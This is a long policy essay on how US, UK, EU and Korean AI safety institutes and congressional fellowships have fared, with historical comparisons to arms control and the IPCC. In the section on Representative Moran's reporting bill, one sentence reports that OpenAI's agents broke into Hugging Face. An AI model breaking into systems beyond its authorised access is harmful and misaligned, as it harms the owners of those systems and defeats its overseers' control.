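Horizon became controversial in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon of Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through it. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the findings in *Fortune* a few days later and called the influence covert.

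Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Their funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The foundation also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot added that Congress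 should have its own permanent experts, which would make programmes like his unnecessary.

The members' offices described a more modest role for the fellows. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Offices have reason to play down an outsider's influence, but members do decide which bills to introduce.

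Later reporting shows a broader programme that still depends on large donors. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave the nonprofit $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows that the largest 2024 gifts came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage money for other donors. The filings don't name those donors, so these records don't provide the full disclosure of the fellows' backers that David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for in 2023.

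Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered the criticism by pointing to TechCongress and AAAS as similar programmes. Horizon has also given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The fellowships are therefore less independent of one another than they appear.

If the fellows were supposed to make Congress regulate advanced AI, they had little success at first. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico report from the following year, described a campaign against such rules led by IBM and Meta. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced models in 2023, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The fellowship put people who knew the subject in important offices within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and Open Philanthropy had committed the first money before most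 of Congress was interested. But neither fact shows that the fellows changed what Congress did once the policy window opened.

### From a draft to a bill

Public records list a bill's sponsors but rarely the aides who wrote it, so it is hard to trace an idea from a draft to an introduced bill. The licensing proposal of 2023 is one of the better documented cases. In April, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a detailed plan to several members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had published a framework that included licences by the time Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September.

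The order of events suggests influence, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also asked Congress to require licences. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was working on the plan, which Congress did not adopt.

It is also unclear whether a Horizon fellow contributed to the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted one, introduced the bill in August 2025, but his office did not answer when the *Washington Examiner* asked whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final act left it out.

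A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closer to Kingdon's description. In late June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Irwin calls the bill the only one that would have forced the company to be open about the attack. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, have since proposed a bill that combines parts of it with a measure on shutting models down. Moran is hiring a fellow to work only on AI, starting in January, though he is not on any of the committees that will write the main AI laws.

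California has gone further than Congress. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. One of the bill's official sponsors was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it after the academics recommended more transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

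Wiener is a good example of a policy entrepreneur because he stayed with the same subject, proposed a different remedy and used the governor's own experts to win the governor over. But only a year passed between the veto and the signature, and AI was in the news throughout, so this was hardly a period of low public attention.

A determined sponsor and a legislature under one party's control probably mattered more to California's success with SB 53 than the number of legislative staff. The legislature has roughly 2,000 staff for 120 members, or about 17 each. Congress and its research agencies had just under 20,000 employees in 2015, or about 37 for each of 535 members, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of jobs. California's legislators also feel short of independent advice. Those interviewed about health policy for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional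 Barriers and Facilitators* all considered independent research agencies the most useful and feasible remedy, and thought closer ties with universities would make them less dependent on lobbyists.

### When a sponsor or an aide leaves

A proposal can survive after the people working on it leave if someone else has a reason to take it over. The ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law that Congress passed in June 2024, took years to write. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* reports that several of the society's fellows contributed to it, including Bradley Williams, a fellow in 2020. Each fellow stayed in Congress only briefly, but the society kept sending new ones, and the nuclear industry wanted the law.

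Proposals on AI risk often lack such a constituency. Senator Mitt Romney said in 2023 that testimony from Alstott and others had confirmed his fear of AI. In December 2024 he and four colleagues introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review advanced models for extreme risks. Romney retired the following month, and the bill expired, as all unfinished bills do at the end of a Congress. His co-sponsors could have reintroduced it, but the senator who had worked hardest for it was no longer there to persuade other Republicans.

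The campaign to revive the Office of Technology Assessment has kept its main sponsors but lost Republican allies. Representatives Mark Takano and Bill Foster, both Democrats, offered measures to fund the office in 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to Graves. They won over three Republican committee chairs, Lamar Smith, Greg Walden and Michael McCaul. Smith left Congress in 2019 and Walden in 2021, and McCaul is retiring in January 2027. Takano and Foster are also sponsors of the bill introduced in October 2026, and Jay Obernolte is its only Republican sponsor. The two Democrats have kept the proposal available for ten years, but they have had to rebuild its Republican support, and the office still has no funding.

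## Mandates, budgets and survival of government AI institutes

Mitt Romney's unsuccessful bill would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. The department already had a small institute that tested advanced AI models, though Congress had never established it by law. Britain had founded a similar institute at the same time, and several other governments followed. These AI safety institutes are the public bodies that work most directly on severe AI risk. They are only two or three years old, but some have already been through a change of government and a change of name.

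### Four institutes and their powers

The British institute began as a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. No act of Parliament established it, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could shrink or close it without a vote. It now receives about £66 million a year.

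The Commerce Department announced the American institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an entry in an online reference work, dates the appointment of the institute's first director to February 2024 and its first $10 million in funding to March. In 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

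Both institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies. A company can refuse to provide a model, and it doesn't have to act on the results.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. The European Commission created the office in early 2024. The EU's AI Act came into force that August and put the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and require changes. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has more than 125 employees, but many promote AI or work on other parts of the Act.

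South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, inside a state electronics research institute. Six days later President Yoon declared martial law, which led to his removal from office. The institute continued under his successor, who came from the opposing party. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it.

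| Institute | Opened | Legal basis | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | No statute | Voluntary agreements |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Announced in November 2023 | No statute | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | The Commission can demand it |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A statute permits it | Voluntary cooperation |

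The British and American institutes have similar legal positions but very different resources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American budget at about a tenth of the British one. The funding estimates differ partly because *Transformer* counts a loan to the American centre, while the Federation compares the centre's $10 million a year with Britain's initial £100 million, which was not a yearly sum.

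In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The British institute releases its testing software for anyone to use and has published a general report on trends in advanced AI, while most of the American centre's published assessments since then have been of Chinese models. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. Companies choose what goes into these documents, so they are an imperfect measure of the institutes' work, but the lack of any findings from the American centre is still surprising because all three models are American.

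### The renamings of 2025 and 2026

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It announced that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a criminal misuse team, which the institute would run jointly with the interior ministry. The institute continued its research on keeping advanced models under human control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

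The American change went further. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The original institute was supposed to develop standards for safety, security and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and help researchers study both emerging risks and known harms. The new list of tasks, reprinted by SSTI, an organization that follows innovation policy, made the centre industry's main point of contact for testing. The list omitted content authentication, and the centre's name dropped the word "safety". The centre was to study "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

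The department also added tasks concerned more with competition than with danger. The centre was to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It continued its work on guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks.

The second American renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed almost exactly the same tasks as those of June 2025,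 with "SI" in place of "AI".

A House bill would give the body a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The wording of the legislation has changed in the same direction as the centre's. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) proposed a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) states a nearly identical purpose but omits those three words.

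### Why the renamings count as maintenance

The renaming of the British institute is maintenance in Peters and Hogwood's sense, in which an organization continues with the same task. The institute kept its staff, department and budget, and continued most of its research.

The American renaming of 2025 is harder to classify, because the department described it as a transformation and did change the centre's tasks. But the centre stayed in NIST with the same yearly appropriation and kept testing advanced models. Paul Christiano, who had joined as head of AI safety under Biden, still held that post in July 2026. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by Chris MacKenzie, quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wanted the centre to survive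 and had reason to be polite, but later events support its reading. The American change is therefore also maintenance, though with a revised mandate, and the change of September 2026 is straightforwardly maintenance.

Lewis's definition would also count the centre as surviving, because its location has not changed. But on the view that any new name ends an organization's previous form, the centre would have ended twice in sixteen months.

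Another body may take over the centre's work sooner than the centre's present status suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from *The Information*, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre in October. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If the testing work moved with the three officials, a White House office would have succeeded the centre, but a count of agencies would show no change because the centre would still exist.

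### Ten million dollars a year

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The amount did not change when Trump succeeded Biden. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, raised the centre's actual budget to about $15 million in each of those two years.

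Almost everyone who has worked out what the centre needs has arrived at a larger figure.

| Proposal or budget | $ million a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | 10 | Appropriated |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | 20 | Proposed authorization |
| Institute for Progress, minimal centre | 26 | Estimate |
| President's budget for 2027 | 27 | Request to Congress |
| Institute for Progress, all assigned tasks | 84 | Estimate |
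| Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | About 100 | Opinion |
| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged centre | 67–155 | Proposal |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, based its estimate on the tasks the Trump administration had already given the centre. It assumed each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the centre's appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 people and no computing power. The Federation's figure is higher because its proposed centre would do more, including warning the president directly about urgent threats and running computers secure enough to protect copies of companies' models from theft.

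Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill is meant to secure the centre and would authorize $20 million for it, less than the president has requested. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House limit that kept such a bill from going above $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

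The American AI centre has an appropriation but no statute. It has worked for years this way, but the administration can reorganize it freely. If H.R. 9363 passed, the president could no longer abolish the centre alone, and the House Science Committee (2026) text would give the government 60 days to set it up. Congress would still have to vote the money every year and could vote less than $20 million, or nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, still exists in statute but has no appropriation.

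The protection would also be temporary, because the section establishing the centre would expire five years after enactment, according to PRIA, a service that summarizes legislation. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would lapse in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

By mid-September the bill had not come to a vote of the full House. According to the headline of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the other AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the floor either. H.R. 9363 will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its predecessor, endorsed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cleared the same committee in September 2024 but expired when that Congress ended.

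### Survival without much influence

Lewis's study of US agencies would have suggested poor odds of survival for the American institute in January 2025, because the new president came from the other party, that party also controlled both houses of Congress, and no statute protected the institute. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the institute's first director left within weeks.

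The US centre survived despite the government's scepticism, probably because it cost little, AI companies wanted one technically competent office to deal with in Washington, and its staff could study Chinese models, which mattered to an administration preoccupied with competition from China. The June 2025 mandate also gave the government its own reasons to keep the centre.

The centre therefore still existed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after that announcement among Trump administration officials, who had spent the previous months dismissing the national security risks of AI. A standing body is supposed to keep its expertise ready for such moments.

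The centre had the expertise, but officials made little use of it. Its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Mythos could do and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. His staff seem to have tested the model days before the government's restrictions took it offline. *Transformer* nevertheless found that the centre was peripheral to the decisions to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over those decisions among themselves. *Transformer*'s main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research on AI risk, but its account relies on named officials and dated events as well as anonymous sources.

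The renewed interest in AI risk also led to more interference with the centre. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. NIST's page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the order may have come late that month or allowed reports on Chinese systems.

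ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could give the staff the influence they lacked in the spring, but could also make it harder for them to deliver findings the president doesn't want to hear. Without published reports, outsiders could not easily tell which had happened.

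The British institute has had an easier time. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It has no more legal power over companies than the American centre, so its greater influence must come mostly from money, staff and a government that wants its advice.

### Bills, an accord and a task force

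Members of Congress responded to the events of 2026 with many bills. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first drafted a broad Great American AI Act. It would have moved the centre out of NIST, authorized $100 million for it, and had it license the private organizations that audit AI models. But the draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took its text on the centre from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Several proposals have thus sought to put the centre in statute, but none has become law.

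On 23 July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on advanced models (Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. In September, senators proposed an emergency off switch for AI, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them.

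*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals under consideration on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
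| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revised version | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give the existing centre the most power, allowing it to require companies to keep people in charge of AI research. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A legal duty to test models also has little effect if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting on another plan for mandatory testing, argues that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that because there are about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

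The administration has meanwhile relied on agreements. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president announced the task force a few days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

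The task force has worked quickly. By mid-October it had started work on a 120-day schedule and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No federal statute backs these deadlines. The president created the task force and can dissolve it, and a company that missed a deadline would break a promise to a powerful government but not a law. If auditors whom the companies choose and pay take over most of the testing, Congress may see less reason to enlarge its own centre.

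### The international network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to connect their institutes, and ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The two largest national institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

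The network's most concrete work is a series of joint tests. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the score. In the second, led by Singapore, they checked whether safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. In the third, in 2025, they tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

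These exercises are modest, but if one government closed its institute, the other members would still have the shared methods and people who know how to use them. The network could not easily replace a lost institute's access to models, because companies grant that access to particular governments. American companies develop most of the leading models, and the US government has instructed its centre to resist foreign regulation it considers unnecessary.

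### What a trough would test

Public attention to AI has been fairly high for as long as these institutes have existed, so none has had to operate through a long period of low attention. Official interest has been less steady. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the political winds "shifted dramatically" after 2023, with the federal government opposing state rules and international meetings turning to investment. Official interest in Washington was low for about fifteen months, from Trump's inauguration to the announcement of Mythos.

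The American centre kept its budget, its place in NIST and much of its testing work through that period. This is evidence of persistence, but fifteen months is short, and the centre still had supporters in Congress and the industry. It lost its director, its right to publish and some of its independence after senior officials became interested in AI risk again. Similarly, the White House cut the arms control agency's budget in 1973, soon after a major agreement. A small expert body may be safer when few powerful people care about its findings.

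In a long trough of public attention, an institute that tests models by agreement would still need companies to grant it access, even when no minister or journalist was asking about it. It would also have to keep staff who could earn far more elsewhere. Kratsios told Congress in July that he hoped to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty", which would help the centre fill posts but would leave it with little institutional memory if new experts stopped coming. The EU's AI Office is better protected because its duties will remain in force until European legislators change them, although the Commission could use its powers less often.

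The next elections may matter more than the level of public attention. A new American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by that August. Both institutes will then be a little over five years old, the age at which US agencies have been most likely to close. In the meantime, their budgets would be a poor guide to how they are doing. A yearly list of the models each institute tested before release, and of the requests companies refused, would be more useful.

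## Case studies of institutions that narrow the issue they sustain

A standing body can keep its staff, budget and yearly report while the issue it works on changes. Social scientists describe three processes that can cause this: routinization, co-optation and narrowing. They often occur together, but each can occur alone.

### Routinization, co-optation and narrowing

In routinization, regular procedure replaces urgent purpose. The German sociologist Max Weber described it in movements that form around an extraordinary leader. The first followers work without pay and care little for ordinary economic life. To last, the movement needs someone to collect contributions and pay the staff, so volunteers become salaried priests or party officials. The priests may all be early followers who still preach exactly what the founder preached, so routinization can leave both the message and the leadership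 unchanged.

Weber also saw advantages in an office's written files, fixed duties and trained staff, and he expected that every official who left would be replaced. These features allow an office to keep working when public attention is low. He was too optimistic about vacancies, though, as the empty White House pandemic office shows.

Co-optation occurs when an organization brings outside groups into its decisions to secure its own survival. The American sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created the authority in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity, make fertilizer and improve farming in a very poor region. Private power companies fought it, and many local leaders distrusted a federal agency. The authority handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which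 had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. A former president of one of these colleges sat on the authority's three-man board.

In return, the authority gained local allies who helped protect its electricity programme. But its farm work came to favour the colleges' usual clients over tenants and Black farmers. It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that helped poor farmers, and gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Routinization can't explain these changes, because they happened within about ten years of the authority's founding, while it was still building dams rapidly. The authority also hardly narrowed its subject, since it continued to work on power, floods and farming.

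Fifty years later, in the reprinted talk *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick (2015) still warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals. *Power Plays*, a later history of the authority, puts more emphasis on political conflict and "ruthless domination". If that account is right, the authority's need for protection may explain less of its bargain with the colleges than Selznick thought.

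An issue narrows when it shrinks to the part that its institutions can measure, fund or defend politically. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed in this way, dropping bias and several other subjects, even though its writers were still working with urgency and no outside group had taken over their decisions.

### From disarmament to a stable balance

In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its nuclear bombs once an international authority over nuclear energy was in place. Fifteen years later the American and Soviet governments still agreed, on paper, that the goal of their talks was "general and complete disarmament". President Kennedy asked Congress for a disarmament agency that year, and by the time he signed the act, the agency's name also included "arms control".

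*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. None of these requires abolishing nuclear weapons. A government might even make the balance more stable by building more weapons, if the new ones were harder to destroy in a first strike.

Negotiators also concentrated on what they could check. Launchers could be counted by satellite, so the SALT I agreements of 1972 limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted missiles with several warheads each. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from roughly 40,000 in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986.

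Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the two superpowers used negotiations to manage their rivalry and quiet other countries while their arsenals grew. Other critics add that the experts acquired a stake in deterrence, because a profession that balances two arsenals has no obvious role without them.

Arms controllers reply that fifteen years of disarmament plans had produced almost nothing, because neither side would disarm without inspections and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors. Limited agreements reduced the danger in the meantime, and both sides learned from them how to verify larger ones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut the long-range arsenals. The end of the Cold War accounts for much of the reduction to today's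 total of about 12,000 warheads, but governments could hardly have written the inspection rules so quickly without the earlier work.

The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 offered an opening for the wider aim of disarmament, but much of the profession that had grown up around the nuclear danger regarded it as a threat. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons and failed to agree because of Reagan's missile defence programme. Many American strategists were alarmed that Reagan had even considered the idea, and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, sharply criticized him for treating deterrence so casually.

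Disarmament survived mostly outside those institutions. The Pugwash conferences continued to advocate it, and in 2017 a coalition of non-nuclear countries and campaigners negotiated a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. More than 70 countries have joined, none of them with nuclear weapons. The critics are therefore right that the official bodies lost the original goal, but the arms controllers have the better argument about results, since nearly every warhead removed by treaty was removed under the narrower approach.

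### Government approval at the IPCC

The IPCC might narrow its subject in a different way, because the governments that use its reports also have to endorse them. Once the chapters of a volume are complete, its authors send a draft summary to governments for written comments and then revise it. Delegates and authors then meet to approve the summary line by line, and every government present has to accept each sentence. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. IPCC (2024) distinguishes this approval from "acceptance", in which governments endorse the long report without discussing it line by line. After acceptance, apart from minor editing, the authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary.

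Governments can therefore remove a finding from the summary, but they can't insert one that has no basis in the chapters. Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) quotes a description of this power as a "one-way valve". Even so, summaries tend to get longer during revision. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final texts of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments and found that all eight had grown, by between 17% and 53%. In the summary they studied most closely, on the impacts of climate change, authors had made 598 of the 886 revisions before the meeting began, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Mach and her co-authors had helped to run the group that wrote this summary, which gave them a reason to view the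 process favourably, but this is unlikely to have affected the word counts.

The cuts affected text about who should do what. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost three figures that sorted countries' emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) explains that governments could not agree on this material. The material remained in the underlying report, but ministers and journalists mostly read the summary.

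The report's authors disagreed about how much this mattered. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group, said the summary was still scientifically credible because authors had kept it consistent with the chapters, according to Carbon Brief. Navroz Dubash and other lead authors argued that government approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports, and called it a "process worth preserving". David Victor, another author, thought this "overly optimistic", according to National Geographic (2014).

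Governments don't always succeed in removing text they dislike. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before passing a given temperature. According to *Changing climate change*, it was among the most controversial topics and reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. The authors had expected resistance and prepared the chapter text for it sentence by sentence. The carbon budget stayed in and has since become one of the most widely used ideas in climate policy.

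Governments can also influence a report without a veto. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines government comments on the 2022 summary about cutting emissions. Authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked, and the resulting changes were often substantial. Authors employed by governments did not show this bias, so Crippa and Bayer attribute it to academic careers, which depend on national research funding and appointments. However, authors in their survey experiment did not favour their own governments, so the explanation is still uncertain. Whatever its cause, the bias helps countries with many scientists, and it does not necessarily make a report more cautious.

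### Whether climate assessments were too cautious

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that the climate assessments erred towards caution, and that scientists were largely responsible. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Much of their evidence came from earlier studies that compared predictions with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than models had predicted.

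Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing faster than the models allowed. The IPCC had no reliable way to forecast this, so it left out any future acceleration and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It stated the omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 0.59 metres as the worst case. Some individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres.

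Brysse and colleagues trace this caution to scientists' habit of demanding more evidence for dramatic claims than for other claims. Criticism reinforces the habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm late winter prevented it, newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release. Groups that must reach consensus may be even more cautious.

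The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the examples suggest. Several of the studies use overlapping data, and sea level appears in most of them. Temperature predictions from the second to fourth assessments were roughly right as a group, and the first assessment predicted too much warming. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, found a shift in the other direction. They used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and from ten American and British news outlets. The summaries stayed within the scientific ranges but leaned towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further.

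Both findings can be true, because Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with what happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared a summary with the longer text behind it. A group can underestimate sea-level rise and still highlight the upper part of its estimate in the summary. Pielke points out in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the study by Galiani and colleagues covers only part of a process that begins when researchers choose which scenarios to model. But the study is evidence against the idea that government approval regularly waters down the science.

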